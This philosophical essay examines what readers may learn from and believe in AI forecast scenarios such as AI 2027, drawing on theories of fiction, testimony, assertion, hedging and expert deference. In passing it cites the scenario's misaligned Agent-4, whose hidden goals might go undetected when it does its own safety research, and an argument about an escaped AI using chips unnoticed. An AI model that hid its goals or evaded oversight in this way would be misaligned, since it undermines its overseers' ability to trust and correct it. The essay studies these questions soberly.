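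The benchmark forecast is in a note to one of the story's chapters, where the authors wrote "We forecast" and gave a score that real AI systems would reach on a real test by the middle of 2025. It is more sensible to treat the notes as separate from the fiction, even though they are in the same document. If the notes were part of the fiction, and fictions contain no assertions, the authors would have asserted nothing when they made this forecast, which is hard to accept.

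The authors did not believe the theft sentence as written, since they knew that OpenBrain and Agent-2 did not exist. They would have been lying if they had asserted it, and nobody accuses them of that. So if testimony must be asserted, the sentence isn't testimony on any of the three views of fiction. On Lackey's definition, however, they may have used it to testify to the forecast behind it, that if AI progresses this fast, China will probably steal a leading American model.

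Elizabeth Fricker, whose argument García-Carpintero summarises, doubts that anyone can fully commit to such an indirect message. Suppose Peter asks whether John will join them for dinner, and Sally answers "John has had dinner". Fricker says that Sally has asserted only that John has eaten. Her hint that he won't come is too ambiguous to commit her to it fully, and Peter is responsible for the inference he draws. The theft is much more ambiguous than Sally's answer. It could hint that such a theft is likely, that it would be easier than people think, or that AI companies should spend more on security. Lackey's definition may count all three as testimony, since a sensible reader might take the sentence in any of these ways, so the definition is a poor guide to what the authors meant to tell anyone.

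Writers can also put a claim forward without asking anyone to accept it on their word. García-Carpintero gives the example of philosophers' talks, where speakers present a claim with the considerations in its favour, and thinks that fictions contain such claims too. This describes the passage on what the misaligned Agent-4 wants quite well. Lifland remembered giving the passage's hypothesis a probability of 10 or 20 percent, which is far too low for an assertion but high enough to make the hypothesis worth discussing.

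Readers can also learn what authors think without being told. In *Learning from Fiction*, Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) describe a person who sees someone take an umbrella on the way out and concludes that it's raining. Currie and Anna Ichino have suggested that people read fiction similarly, treating how a work is written as a sign of what its author seriously believes. The *AI 2027* group's failure to write a realistic ending with a long pause is evidence that it thought such a pause unlikely, though no sentence in the story says so. But choices can have other causes, which makes them weaker evidence of belief. For example, the group kept OpenBrain's large lead partly to avoid rewriting.

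### Why a story is weak grounds for belief

Stokke argues that even if fiction does contain testimony, readers cannot learn from it in the way they ordinarily learn from what people tell them. His argument uses defeaters, which are considerations that remove or weaken the justification for a belief. Some defeaters are reasons to think the belief is false. If you learned at school that Julius Caesar died in 44 BCE, an article reporting new evidence for 43 BCE would be a defeater of this kind. Others only undermine your grounds for believing it. If you discover that your history teacher was incompetent, you have no reason to prefer another date, but you can no longer rely on the lesson.

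Stokke returns to Byatt's sentence about the Fabian Society, which is what Currie and Stock call "non-accidentally true" because Byatt was guided by the historical evidence. She would have written 1885 if the split had happened that year, and she would still have written 1884 if Queen Victoria had been slightly taller. If readers can learn any facts from a novel just by taking the author's word, they should be able to learn this one.

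A reader who knows nothing about the Fabians might come across the sentence only in the novel. Stokke thinks she clearly isn't justified in believing it. The sentence is as well founded as it would be in a history book, so Stokke concludes that appearing in a work of fiction is itself a defeater. It undermines her grounds for believing the sentence without giving her any reason to think that the Fabians split in some other year. It also applies whether or not the sentence is an assertion, because even if Byatt was plainly asserting it, the reader has no way of knowing that it is one of the sentences to believe.

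According to Stokke, this is because much of the content of fiction is made up, and a made-up statement can be true only by luck. In his example, Sue hates her boss and invents a story that the boss moved funds illegally. By coincidence, the boss did. Bob believes Sue and so has a true belief, but he doesn't know that the boss is a criminal, because Sue would have told him the same thing even if the boss were innocent.

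Further evidence can remove the defeater, often at once. Most of Byatt's readers know that the Fabian Society existed and that historical novelists tend to respect well-known dates. Someone who learns from Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* that Thomas Cromwell's father was called Walter usually has similar background knowledge. But if she knew only that the book was about Cromwell, then for all she could tell, it might be a book like *Abraham Lincoln, Vampire Hunter*. With ordinary testimony, by contrast, even philosophers who think that we need positive reasons to believe what people tell us don't think that hearing it from someone counts against it.

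Tilmann Köppe disagrees about how much of an obstacle this is. Köppe and Langkau's *Fiction, Self-Knowledge and Knowledge of the Self* starts from a sceptic's example, the statement in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that the town of Maycomb is "some twenty miles east of Finch's Landing". Harper Lee may have checked some of her geography and invented the rest, and readers can't tell from the novel which is which. Köppe's answer, from an earlier paper, is that people check what they read in novels just as they check what an informant tells them, mainly against what they already know, so justified belief is no harder to get from a novel. He and Stokke agree about well-informed readers but differ about readers who have nothing to check the novel against. Stokke seems to be right about those readers, since many people would follow a stranger's directions to a town they had never heard of, but few would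 set out for one because it was in a novel.

### Whether the argument applies to scenarios

Jeffrey Lewis's book about a nuclear war with North Korea is labeled a novel on its cover, so Stokke's argument applies to it directly. *AI 2027* is harder to classify. If the author's intentions decide what is fiction, as Searle holds, then it is partly fiction, because the group meant only its main points as forecasts. Stokke accepts that some works are borderline cases of fiction, and that it is unclear whether his defeater applies to them.

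His explanation of the defeater is more useful here than the label. The defeater applies when a work contains many made-up statements, and the story in *AI 2027* does. The 25 servers, the early-morning alert and the leaked memo are all invented. So a reader who knows only that a sentence comes from the story has no good grounds for believing it, even if the authors sincerely call the whole story their best guess.

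That need not count against the rest of the website. One objection to Stokke is that the BBC broadcasts a lot of drama, but people are still justified in believing its news. He replies that their source is the news programme, not the BBC as a whole, and that broadcasters use music, credits and studio desks to mark where one programme ends and the next begins. The foreword, boxes and notes of *AI 2027* can likewise be separate sources from the story. A reader who trusts the authors can believe the impact claim without first showing that it isn't part of the plot.

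Notes can also give readers reason to believe particular claims in the story. According to Stokke, anyone with grounds for thinking that a statement is not made up can remove the defeater. The "we think" in the box beside the theft gives readers a reason to take Chinese spying on AI companies seriously as a forecast, while the "we imagine" before the 25 servers confirms that they should not believe that figure.

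But including notes and appendices isn't enough to do this. The group made its timelines model after choosing the story's date, so anyone who believed the date because of the model would be mistaking a later explanation of the date for its source.

When a note does remove the defeater, it works as testimony, because the reader takes the authors' word that they mean this part seriously. The story then adds little to her justification, since she could have believed the note without reading about the servers. She also can't look for confirmation in an encyclopedia, as Byatt's readers can, because none records what Chinese spies did in February 2027. She can find out whether they have stolen from technology companies before, and if they have, that would support the general forecast but not the specific month.

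Authors sometimes call their work fiction only after critics have found mistakes. Stokke imagines a writer called Milary Hantel who publishes a book with an academic press, as history, in which Anne Boleyn poisons Henry VIII. When reviewers attack it, Hantel says it was always a novel. Stokke points out that people cannot intend what they believe to be impossible. So either Hantel unreasonably expected readers to recognise a book packaged as history as fiction, or she did not expect this and is lying now. *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal, so defending a failed benchmark forecast as only a story would raise much the same problem. That defence would work for the 25 servers, because the phrase "we imagine" was in the original text.

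### True by accident, or for a reason

Byatt's sentence was non-accidentally true because it depended on what had happened. No sentence about the future can depend on events in that way. Suppose Chinese spies steal a leading American model in February 2027. If they had waited until May, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, would still have dated the theft to February. The sentence about the theft therefore fails Currie and Stock's test even if something very like it comes true.

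But this test is too strict for forecasts. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a storm will hit the coast would have predicted the same thing if the storm had turned away at the last minute, yet people don't regard a good forecaster's successes as luck. A fairer test is whether the authors would have written something different if the evidence available at the time had been different, and whether evidence of that kind is usually a good guide to what happens. Wack's flood on the Ganges passes easily, because there would have been no warning without heavy rain upstream, and such rain is reliably followed by a flood.

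The broad outline of the theft passes the first half of this test. It rests on the authors' low opinion of AI companies' security, so they would presumably have written a different story if security had been much better. The year does less well, because it stayed the same when Kokotajlo's median moved later. He says a large change in the evidence would have moved it, but a small one did not. If AGI does arrive in 2027, the authors will deserve some credit, but less than if they had kept the date current. Only a record of past forecasts can show whether their kind of evidence is a good guide.

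### What readers can work out for themselves

People can learn some things from stories without trusting the author. The philosopher Tamar Gendler distinguishes two ways of learning from a narrative, which she calls "clearinghouse" and "factory". In the first, the author deliberately puts a fact into the story and the reader takes it out, as with the name of Cromwell's father. Gendler compares this to learning from testimony. In the second, the reader comes to see that something is true by thinking about the story, which she compares to learning from a model. Many readers of *A Christmas Carol* conclude that greed leads to unhappiness, although Dickens never says so. Stokke's argument doesn't apply to such conclusions, because it concerns only what a fiction's statements communicate.

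The philosopher David Lewis, quoted by García-Carpintero, explains how people can learn about the world from a story without relying on its author. They have a great deal of evidence from living in the world, Lewis says, but they haven't drawn all the conclusions it supports. If something is obviously true in a story, they may ask whether it is also true in reality, and sometimes they find that they already had good reason to think so.

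In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 for the safety research that might reveal Agent-4's own goals. A reader can see why the company would struggle to trust the results, because she already knows what can happen when people mark their own work. She can see this whether or not Kokotajlo is a good forecaster. But she has learned only that a company in this position would have a problem, not that any company will be in it or that its AI will have bad goals.

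Often the two kinds of learning depend on each other. Currie and colleagues discuss the 1964 film *Fail Safe*, which purports to show how an accidental American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union could happen despite the controls at US bomber command. A viewer who trusted its account of those controls would have had some reason to think nuclear war more likely. But it is widely accepted that the film misrepresents them, so the accident it depicts could not have happened that way. Lifland's argument that a misaligned AI would stay inside its company has a similar weak point because it relies on a claim about how few powerful chips an escaped AI could use unnoticed. Anyone can follow the reasoning, but a reader who knows nothing about chips has to take that claim on trust.

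Currie is largely sceptical about learning from fiction, and a chapter he wrote with colleagues gives several reasons. Thought experiments in science and philosophy work best when they are short and address one precise problem. Novels have subplots, surprises and characters who provoke strong feelings, which distract readers from judging whether events are plausible. A writer can also make an opinion attractive by giving it to a likeable character, which is no reason to accept it. And when Henry James describes a delicate understanding between a father and daughter in *The Golden Bowl*, there is no obvious way to check whether people behave like that. *AI 2027* is open to the same doubts. It has spies, a whistleblower and a secret committee, and in one ending almost everyone dies. A reader caught up in these events will find it harder to notice that a step in the plot was unlikely.

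Currie and colleagues reply that non-fiction is full of rhetoric too, and that someone reading a novel can always stop and think. This only partly defends a scenario, because its authors could have published a table of probabilities instead. Lewis's explanation offers a better reply. If the story only has to raise a question, it doesn't matter much whether it is a good place to answer it. A reader who has asked whether a company can trust safety research done by the AI it is investigating can then put the story down and think about real companies. Planners need invented failures for the same purpose, because they have to raise such questions before a plan goes wrong.

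This argument supports using stories to learn how something could happen, but not how likely it is. The theft may seem probable to a reader because it is probable or because it is told well, and she can't find out which by rereading the story. She needs evidence from outside it or a reason to trust its writers.

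## What a prediction commits its author to, and what a hedge takes away

Readers who trust a scenario's writers still have to work out how much those writers have committed themselves to. Writing that an event will happen seems to commit a writer to more than writing that it will probably happen, and both seem to commit her to more than calling the whole text one plausible path. Philosophers have mostly studied these differences in short everyday remarks about, say, who left a party, but their arguments apply to forecasts too.

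### Whether forecasters have to know

Many philosophers think people should assert only what they know. Timothy Williamson, the rule's best-known defender, compares breaking it to giving an order without the authority to do so, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains. The way people talk supports the rule. If a colleague says the office is closed, it is natural to ask how she knows. It would be very odd for her to say "The office is closed, but I don't know that it is", although both halves could be true.

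Most forecasts seem to break this rule. In April 2025 nobody knew how superhuman AI would affect the next ten years, or how well programming agents would score that summer. So critics have used predictions as counterexamples to the rule. In *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, Benton discusses John Williams's case of a man who looks at the sky and says emphatically that it will rain soon, while admitting that he doesn't know it will. Benton denies that such cases refute the rule.

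One way to defend forecasters is to treat predicting as a separate act with a lower standard than asserting. Benton and Turri (2013), in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, argue that people may predict whatever they properly expect, meaning whatever their evidence makes more likely than not. On their scale, a guess needs no evidence and earns no credit if it comes true, while a prediction needs some evidence and earns a little credit. An assertion requires knowledge, and a guarantee requires speakers to know that they know. Benton and Turri also point out that predictions can be in the present tense, as when a climatologist says of the late twenty-first century, "The polar caps completely melt". So the sentences in *AI 2027* can be predictions even though they are in the present tense.

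Cariani's *On Predicting* concludes that "I predict" does not assert the thing predicted, whereas a plain "will" usually does. Someone can say "I predict that she will win, but I don't know that she will", but "She will win, but I don't know that she will" sounds as bad as the remark about the office. On this view, *AI 2027* would have committed itself to more in the impact claim by leaving out "We predict". If testimony must be asserted, the claim as written is testimony only to an expectation.

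Cariani thinks Benton and Turri's standard is slightly too high. A football fan can predict that Spain will win the World Cup without thinking Spain is more likely to win than all the other teams combined. Her evidence only has to make Spain more likely to win than any other single team. This matters a great deal for predicting dates. The forecaster who gave 2027 a 20 percent chance of being the year AGI arrives, and gave every later year less, may predict 2027 if someone asks her which year it will be, just as the fan predicts Spain. But if someone asks whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2027, the only alternative is that it won't, which she considers four times as likely. She should then predict that it won't, even though her beliefs are the same.

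In the New York Times column that The Star reprinted, Kokotajlo said "we predict" AIs better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", which sounds like an answer to the second question. His median for AGI was 2028 by then, so he met Benton and Turri's standard only if "or so" extends into 2028, as it reasonably might.

Cariani adds that people shouldn't predict something unless there is a serious possibility of finding out whether it is true. Nobody will ever find out whether spies robbed OpenBrain, because the company doesn't exist, so the theft is not a proper prediction as written. The conditional forecast behind it has a better claim to be one. Cariani allows predictions like "If Liz runs, she will win", provided that Liz might run, and in April 2025 it was possible that AI would progress as fast as it does in the story.

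In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) defend forecasters more radically, by denying that even plain assertions require knowledge. Suppose that Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and each of the other 1,500 belongs to a different colleague. If someone asks who is going to win, "It'll be Claire" seems a good answer, though she has only a 25 percent chance. Mandelkern and Dorst also describe a game show contestant who admits that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. When the host tells her to guess, she says "The war started in 1760". She has the date wrong, but she has not spoken improperly, and it would be strange to ask her how she knows.

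Speakers seem to trade accuracy against informativeness, so a claim with weak evidence can be worth making if it is informative enough. *AI 2027* gives a similar reason for telling a detailed story. "AI will affect national security" is almost certainly true but hardly worth reading, while a claim about which country will steal what, and when, is more likely to be wrong but much more useful.

Mandelkern and Dorst admit that their view is unorthodox, and some readers will feel that "It'll be Claire" is just a loose way of saying that Claire has the best chance. But they seem right that the standard for asserting something varies with the setting. A witness under oath should not say something merely because she thinks it, whereas friends arguing about an election all understand that none of them knows who will win. A confident "will" misleads none of those friends, but it could easily mislead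 a reader new to AI, who may not realise how little the experts know about the timing. On any of these views a forecast can be proper without being knowledge, so that reader needs the authors to say how far short of knowledge it falls.

### What a hedge signals

Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a plain statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true, and that a hedge replaces this signal with a weaker one. "I think" signals only that she thinks so, and "probably" signals that her evidence makes it probable. "I know" cannot be a hedge, because it repeats what a plain statement already signals. Without hedges, anyone unsure would have to keep quiet or pretend to know. Hedges let them share what they think while warning others of the risk in relying on it.

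Van Elswyk proposes a single rule for plain and hedged statements, that speakers must be in the position they signal. Someone breaks it by supporting a claim she believes is false, or by stating as fact something she has only guessed. Most people follow the rule, partly because others blame them when they don't, and van Elswyk thinks this is why hearers can normally believe what people tell them. But they may believe it only as strongly as the speaker signalled. If a forecaster says that a theft is possible, her word alone does not justify believing that it will happen. Readers could go further if they had other evidence, such as knowing that this forecaster says "possible" about things she is sure of.

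The same rule determines what the speaker has to answer for. The table applies it to an invented forecaster.

| What she writes | What a reader may believe on her word | What she must be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese agents will steal a leading American model in 2027. | That they will | How do you know? |
| They will probably steal one. | That it is more likely than not | Why is it probable? |
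| It is possible that they will steal one. | That the evidence leaves it open | What leaves it open? |

Suppose a journalist reads the middle sentence and reports that China will steal a model. If her editor asks how she knows, she can't refer him to the forecaster, who never claimed to know. She could have done so if she had written "probably". In van Elswyk's account, a hedge therefore reduces what readers are entitled to believe and what the author must answer for by the same amount.

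He also thinks that speakers are responsible for the position they signal, not for the truth of what they say. If the forecaster wrote that a theft was probable, and had good evidence for that, she has done nothing wrong if no theft occurs. But if she wrote that a theft will happen, she signalled that she knew it would. Nobody can know something false, so she has broken the rule however good her evidence was, though she may have an excuse. This gives forecasters a strong reason to hedge even when they are fairly confident.

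### Whether hedges serve readers or writers

A suspicious reader may think forecasters hedge mainly to protect themselves. The linguist Eric McCready has proposed something similar. As van Elswyk summarises it, McCready holds that when a speaker hedges, her reputation doesn't improve if she was right or suffer if she was wrong.

Van Elswyk agrees that people use hedges this way but argues that this can't be what hedges are for. A way of speaking survives only if it benefits both speakers and hearers, and hearers gain nothing when a speaker protects her reputation. Because hearers are speakers themselves, they would also see what she was doing. They would suspect that she was deceiving them or had little confidence in her claim, and would start to ignore hedged claims. Speakers would then have no reason to hedge. He also notes that words such as "probably" and "I think" are about evidence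 and belief, not reputation. English has other phrases for avoiding the consequences of speaking, such as "You didn't hear this from me" and "Don't hold me to this". Someone who says "Don't hold me to this, but the office is closed" has still signalled that she knows it is closed.

This argument explains why people hedge, but it can't show that any particular hedge is honest. A self-protective "probably" may work because most people use the word sincerely. Van Elswyk accepts this, and says people often signal less than they could to avoid difficult questions, to protect their reputations or to be polite to someone who dislikes their politics. His rule allows this, since anyone who knows something also thinks it. Such people are very hard to catch because they can always say that they had doubts.

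Hedging still deprives hearers of information. Suppose a forecaster privately gives the theft a 70 percent chance but calls it "possible" because she is afraid of ridicule. A reader who had given it 5 percent has no reason to revise that estimate and may underestimate a serious danger. The hedge may even mislead the reader, because people usually assume that a speaker who makes a weak claim couldn't have made a stronger one. Van Elswyk concludes that "the speaker's strategic gain is the hearer's epistemic loss". Critics who tell forecasters to add more caveats should remember that a caveat is also inaccurate if it overstates the author's doubts.

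McCready's account also suggests that an author who doesn't want blame for her misses should not claim credit for her hits. The *AI 2027* website does claim credit, calling Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario "surprisingly successful", and it says that the authors are "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions". They have given up the protection McCready describes, at least for those predictions.

### Responsibility as a reason to believe

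Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that when someone tells you something, she openly takes responsibility for its truth, and this gives you a reason to believe it. That reason differs in kind from evidence such as footprints in the snow. Graham (2020), reviewing Moran's later book, gives the example of Sang-Hee, who tells him that a shop closes early. He believes her and changes his plans. For Moran, it matters that Graham believes Sang-Hee herself and doesn't just treat her words as a sign of when the shop closes. Her assurance alone doesn't make the reason a good one, which also depends on such things as whether she is reliable.

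Van Elswyk, unlike Moran, thinks the rule about signalling gives hearers their justification and speakers their responsibility, but that neither produces the other. The two views have different consequences for an author who writes "Don't hold us to this". On Moran's view, she has withdrawn the responsibility that gave readers a reason to believe her. They may still study her text for clues to what she believes, but they can no longer simply take her word. On van Elswyk's view, she has tried to escape blame without changing what she signalled about her evidence, and readers may wonder why.

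It also matters whether she was speaking to anyone in particular. In *Assertion and Testimony*, Hinchman points out that English speakers assert a proposition but tell a person. In an earlier paper, *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), Hinchman argues that a speaker who tells someone something, rather than merely asserting it in their presence, can become responsible for getting them into trouble. Scenario writers do some of each. The *AI 2027* website encourages readers to "debate and counter this scenario", which invites argument more than trust. But it also introduces Lifland as first on a forecasting leaderboard and Kokotajlo as someone whose "previous AI predictions have held up well". Those details would hardly matter if the authors only wanted readers to assess their arguments, so the authors seem to be asking for some trust as well.

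Moran's view is harder to apply to probabilistic forecasts, because it isn't obvious how someone could take 60 percent of the responsibility for a claim. He could reply that the forecaster takes full responsibility for a weaker claim, that the event is probable. This is sometimes right, but it treats hedging a claim as switching to a different one, and people usually distinguish the two.

### Hedges, weaker claims and disclaimers

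The same words can hedge one claim or make another, depending on the question they answer. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) give the example "Jane probably left the party". If the question was who left, the sentence is a hedged answer, and someone can correct it by replying "That's false. Only Jack left". But if the question was who probably left, the speaker has made a full-strength claim about probability, and to correct her, someone has to say that Jane was unlikely to leave. Van Elswyk shows in *Hedging in discourse* that "possible" and "might" work the same way. If someone asks whether a houseplant might have wilted, "Yes, it might have" isn't a hedge.

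Traditional scenario planners ask what could happen, so when they write "a war could cut off the oil", they claim only that this is possible. They should know that it is possible, but they were not wrong if no war comes. *AI 2027* asks more than one question. Its foreword says that the heads of leading AI companies expect AGI within five years, then asks "What might that look like?". As an answer to that question, the story says only that the future might look like this. But its authors wrote it by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", and an answer to that question is a forecast. Readers who disagree about whether *AI 2027* predicts anything may just have different questions in mind.

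A framing disclaimer, unlike a hedge or a weaker claim, covers a whole text, so readers can't tell whether to trust every sentence slightly less or a few sentences much less. Some framing disclaimers at least describe the authors' position. The footnote in *AI 2027* about "something like our mode" shows readers what sort of estimate they are getting. They learn much less from "This is not a prediction", which rules out one description without offering another. "Don't hold us to any of this" would give them no information about the authors' evidence.

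### How likely is "plausible"?

An author who calls her story "one plausible path" still claims that it is plausible. A critic can fairly ask her to defend that claim, and she would be wrong if the story depended on something impossible, such as building a chip factory in a week. But she hasn't said how probable a path must be to count as plausible. One author's threshold might be a 1 percent chance, and another's might be 20 percent.

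Suppose an expert calls the theft of a leading American model during 2027 plausible, and the reader, as before, gives it a 5 percent chance. If the expert means at least 1 percent, the reader already agrees and learns nothing, but if the expert means at least 20 percent, the expert is saying that the danger is at least four times as great as the reader thought.

The difference could also lead two managers who agree with the same sentence to make opposite decisions. Suppose a theft would cost an AI company $5 billion and the company could prevent it by spending $200 million. With a 1 percent chance of theft, the expected loss is $50 million, so the protection costs four times what it saves. With a 20 percent chance, the expected loss is $1 billion, five times the cost of the protection.

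Calling an event "plausible" without giving a probability also makes an expert's record hard to judge. Suppose she calls ten unrelated events plausible and none of them happens. If she meant that each had a 1 percent chance, there was a 90 percent chance of that result (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so it gives readers little reason to doubt her. If she meant 20 percent, there was only an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), and readers should begin to doubt her judgement. Because she never said which she meant, she can claim afterwards that it was the lower one.

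"Plausible" is even harder to interpret when the story is longer. If a story contains fifty details, each with a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all fifty are right is about half a percent (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). A story as detailed as *AI 2027* could not have a 20 percent chance, or probably even a 1 percent chance, of being right in every detail. "Plausible" must then apply to something looser, such as the general course of events. The authors would have to say which events that includes before anyone could give it a probability.

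*AI 2027* uses the word "plausible" in several ways. Its website calls it plausible that AI's final advance past human ability could go up to about five times slower or faster than in the story, but doesn't give the likelihood of those extremes. The PDF edition calls it "strikingly plausible that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade". "Strikingly" suggests a probability well above 1 percent, but "could" weakens the claim, which literally means only that the possibility is plausible. Alexander's description of the story as "80th percentile fast" is much more helpful, because readers can compare it with their own estimate.

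A team that can't agree on a single number could still give a range, such as "We think this has between a 5 and a 30 percent chance." That range is wide, but the company's managers could still conclude from it that the protection is worth buying, since $200 million is only 4 percent of $5 billion, which is below even the low estimate.

### Whether a disclaimer cancels what comes after it

Scenario authors can't cancel a definite claim with a general warning. A hiking guide might warn on its first page that all walking times are approximate, then say on page 40 that there is a spring at the top of the pass. If a walker relies on the spring and finds none, the warning doesn't excuse the error, because it was only about walking times and the claim about the spring was definite.

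The authors called the document "one of many possible futures", which withdraws none of its forecasts. They would still be committed to the benchmark forecast even if they had called the whole document fiction, because in a sentence like "This is only a story, and we forecast that agents will score 85 percent", the second half cancels the first.

Authors can also doubt a text as a whole while standing behind each part of it. Many non-fiction writers admit in the preface that their book must contain some mistakes, but this doesn't entitle readers to ignore any particular page. Mandelkern and Dorst give a numerical example. Ninety-eight people have accepted an invitation to a gala, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of coming. The host should be confident about every guest, but there is only a 37 percent chance that all of them will come. In the same way, the *AI 2027* team could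 be confident of many separate claims and still say truthfully that it doesn't expect the whole story to happen. A critic who shows that one of those claims is false has still found a mistake.

A disclaimer matters for sentences that could be read as either forecast or fiction. The *AI 2027* website puts global capital spending on AI in 2026 at $1 trillion, with no "we forecast" beside the figure. If the foreword had called everything in the story invented, readers would have had to treat the figure as fiction. But the foreword gives predictive accuracy as the goal, and a box beside the 2026 figures calls the forecast up to that point more grounded, so readers can reasonably treat the figure as an estimate. This framing therefore commits the authors more strongly to it.

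Readers can also lose track of how far a hedge reaches. When Alexander summarises the scenario in his launch post for Astral Codex Ten, he puts "we think that" before his sentence about 2025 and 2026. In the next sentence he says, without a hedge, that coding agents in 2027 will cause an intelligence explosion that "plows through the human level sometime in mid-2027". Anyone reading the whole paragraph will probably apply "we think" to both sentences. But someone who sees only the second sentence quoted in a newspaper or on social media will find a plain statement, which by van Elswyk's account signals knowledge.

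### Who answers for a foreseeable misreading

People can also lead others to believe things without stating them. An interviewer asks a job candidate whether she is good at statistics, and she replies that she attended a year-long course in data analysis. Her answer is true, but she doesn't mention that she failed every exam. If the interviewer complains later, she can reply that she never said she was good at statistics. Philosophers say that a speaker insinuates a point when she conveys it without stating it and is ready to deny having made it.

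The title *AI 2027* suggests that something enormous will happen in AI that year, and its authors can truthfully say they never promised this. But they don't fit the description of insinuation, which works only if the hearer isn't given the correcting fact. The candidate keeps her exam results to herself, whereas the authors said in a footnote, from the first day, that their median dates were later.

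People can be at fault for misleading others even if they never asked anyone to take their word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses Kant's example of someone who packs a suitcase so that others will think he is going on a journey. He has told them nothing, so he hasn't broken a rule about telling, but he has deliberately misled them. It is less clear whether an author is at fault for publishing something they could see would mislead some readers.

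Van Elswyk's account gives such an author a good defence. She is responsible only for beliefs as strong as those she signalled, and a reader who turns "most likely year" into "expected date" has added the extra confidence himself. No author can prevent every misreading, particularly of a long text that many people know only from headlines. If she were responsible for all of them, she might publish nothing, and readers would lose a forecast that could have helped them. The *AI 2027* team also did more than most writers to invite correction, by offering to take bets and paying people who found errors.

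Readers have a good case too. They can't ask a website "Are you sure?" when it makes a surprising claim, as they could ask someone in conversation, so its authors have to answer the obvious questions in advance. The authors also understand the difference between a mode and a median much better than most of their readers. It would be unfair for them to choose a striking title, benefit from the attention, and then blame people who took it at face value.

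A sensible rule is that authors share responsibility for a misreading if attentive readers were likely to make it and the authors could have foreseen and easily prevented it. By this rule, the *AI 2027* team is not responsible for readers who think OpenBrain is a real company, because *AI 2027* states that it is fictional. The team does bear some responsibility for readers who thought 2027 was its median. The footnote shows that the team knew its median could differ from the scenario's year, and the explanation it finally added in the foreword took fewer than thirty words.

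The race ending is a more serious case. The authors say they wrote it by following what seemed most plausible, so an attentive reader could easily conclude that they confidently expected human extinction if the race went on. Most of them did not, and they could have said so in one sentence beside the 2030 entry.

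## How far a reader should defer to an expert's scenario

A reader may accept that Kokotajlo and his colleagues know far more about AI than she does and still be unsure how far to defer to them. The simplest option is to defer completely. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) describes deferring in this way to his local weather forecaster. If the forecaster's probability for rain is 60 percent, so is Elga's.

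A reader can apply this rule only if she knows the expert's probability, and a story doesn't include one. In the sentence about the theft, China's leaders order their spies to steal Agent-2, but readers can't tell from it whether the authors gave such a theft a 20 or a 90 percent chance. A reader who defers to the sentence literally will be nearly certain of a theft, which is more than the authors have claimed. To defer to the authors, she has to look for their probabilities in the boxes, footnotes and interviews, and adopt those.

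### Why the likeliest story is still unlikely

In an invented example, a forecaster writes a story with five steps. A company automates its programming and then its research, a foreign government steals its best model, the two countries begin a race, and the company loses control of its AI. She gives each step a 70 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has about a 17 percent chance of happening (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168), so a reader who defers to her completely should put the odds at about five to one against it.

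It may still be the most likely story she could have told. Suppose each step has two possible outcomes, and the more likely one has a 70 percent chance even after an earlier surprise. A story in which only the theft doesn't happen as expected has a chance of about 7 percent (0.7⁴ × 0.3), less than half that of the original. But the single surprise could come at any of the five steps, so the chance of exactly one surprise is 36 percent, about twice the chance of none. On average, she should expect 1.5 surprises in five steps and 15 in fifty.

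An author who writes down the most likely event at every step includes no surprises, which is why Lifland thought *AI 2027* should have contained more strange events. Adding surprises makes the story more typical of the futures its author expects, but she has to choose particular ones, and each choice makes that exact story less likely. Readers can do better by asking what many of the possible stories have in common. The forecaster gives the first two steps together a 49 percent chance, but she might be more confident that some foreign government will try to steal a leading model, since that could happen in stories that otherwise go differently.

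### Whether the modal year misleads

Dates raise a similar problem. Another invented forecaster has these credences about AGI:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 16% |
| 2028 | 14% | 30% |
| 2029 | 11% | 41% |
| 2030 | 8% | 49% |
| 2031 | 5% | 54% |
| Later or never | 46%, spread thinly | |

Suppose an expert thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but her median estimate is 2031. If she writes a story in which AGI arrives in 2027, some people will think she has misled them.

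One critic of *AI 2027* thought the choice of 2027 was slightly disingenuous. Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 and Lifland's 2031, so the critic considered 2029 or 2030 the natural choice. The critic also worried that people would dismiss the whole warning if 2027 passed without AGI. One of the authors replied that using the modal year is fine as long as it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. In the table, 2027 barely passes this test, with 16 percent of the forecaster's probability.

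A defender of the authors argued that their later medians allowed for delays that were each unexpected. To set a story in the median year, a writer would have to make up specific delays.

Setting a story in the forecaster's median year can mislead readers too. Many people would assume that a story called "AI 2031" was set in the most likely year, but she considers 2031 less than a third as likely as 2027.

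No single year can represent her whole forecast, so the authors' reply depends mainly on its condition about openness. A reader who mistakes 2027 for the median will think the forecaster gives AGI a 50 percent chance by the end of that year, about three times the real figure. If the reader then defers completely, the reader will adopt a credence the forecaster never had. Choosing the modal year was defensible, but the critic was right to worry about people who knew only the title. The invented forecaster could help them by adding a subtitle like "a one-in-six chance by the end of 2027".

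### Better informed or better at judging

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes experts who have more information from experts who weigh information better. Elga's weather forecaster normally does both. If she is drunk, she still has plenty of information but can't interpret it properly. She can also have good judgement but lack an important fact, for example that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. In that case her 5 percent chance of rain is too low for him to adopt, and he should ask what probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. If P′ is her probability function, H is the claim and X is his extra information, he should adopt P′(H | X), not P′(H).

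People who read a scenario long after its publication are in the cloud-seeder's position, because they know what has happened since. Suppose someone finds the forecast in the table at the start of 2029, when AGI has not arrived. The forecaster gave 2029 an 11 percent chance, but she also put 30 percent on years that have now passed. Since AGI did not arrive in those years, her chance for 2029 becomes about 16 percent (0.11 ÷ 0.70). This assumes that the two years revealed nothing else about AI, so in practice the reader should look for a newer forecast. The *AI 2027* team has published several.

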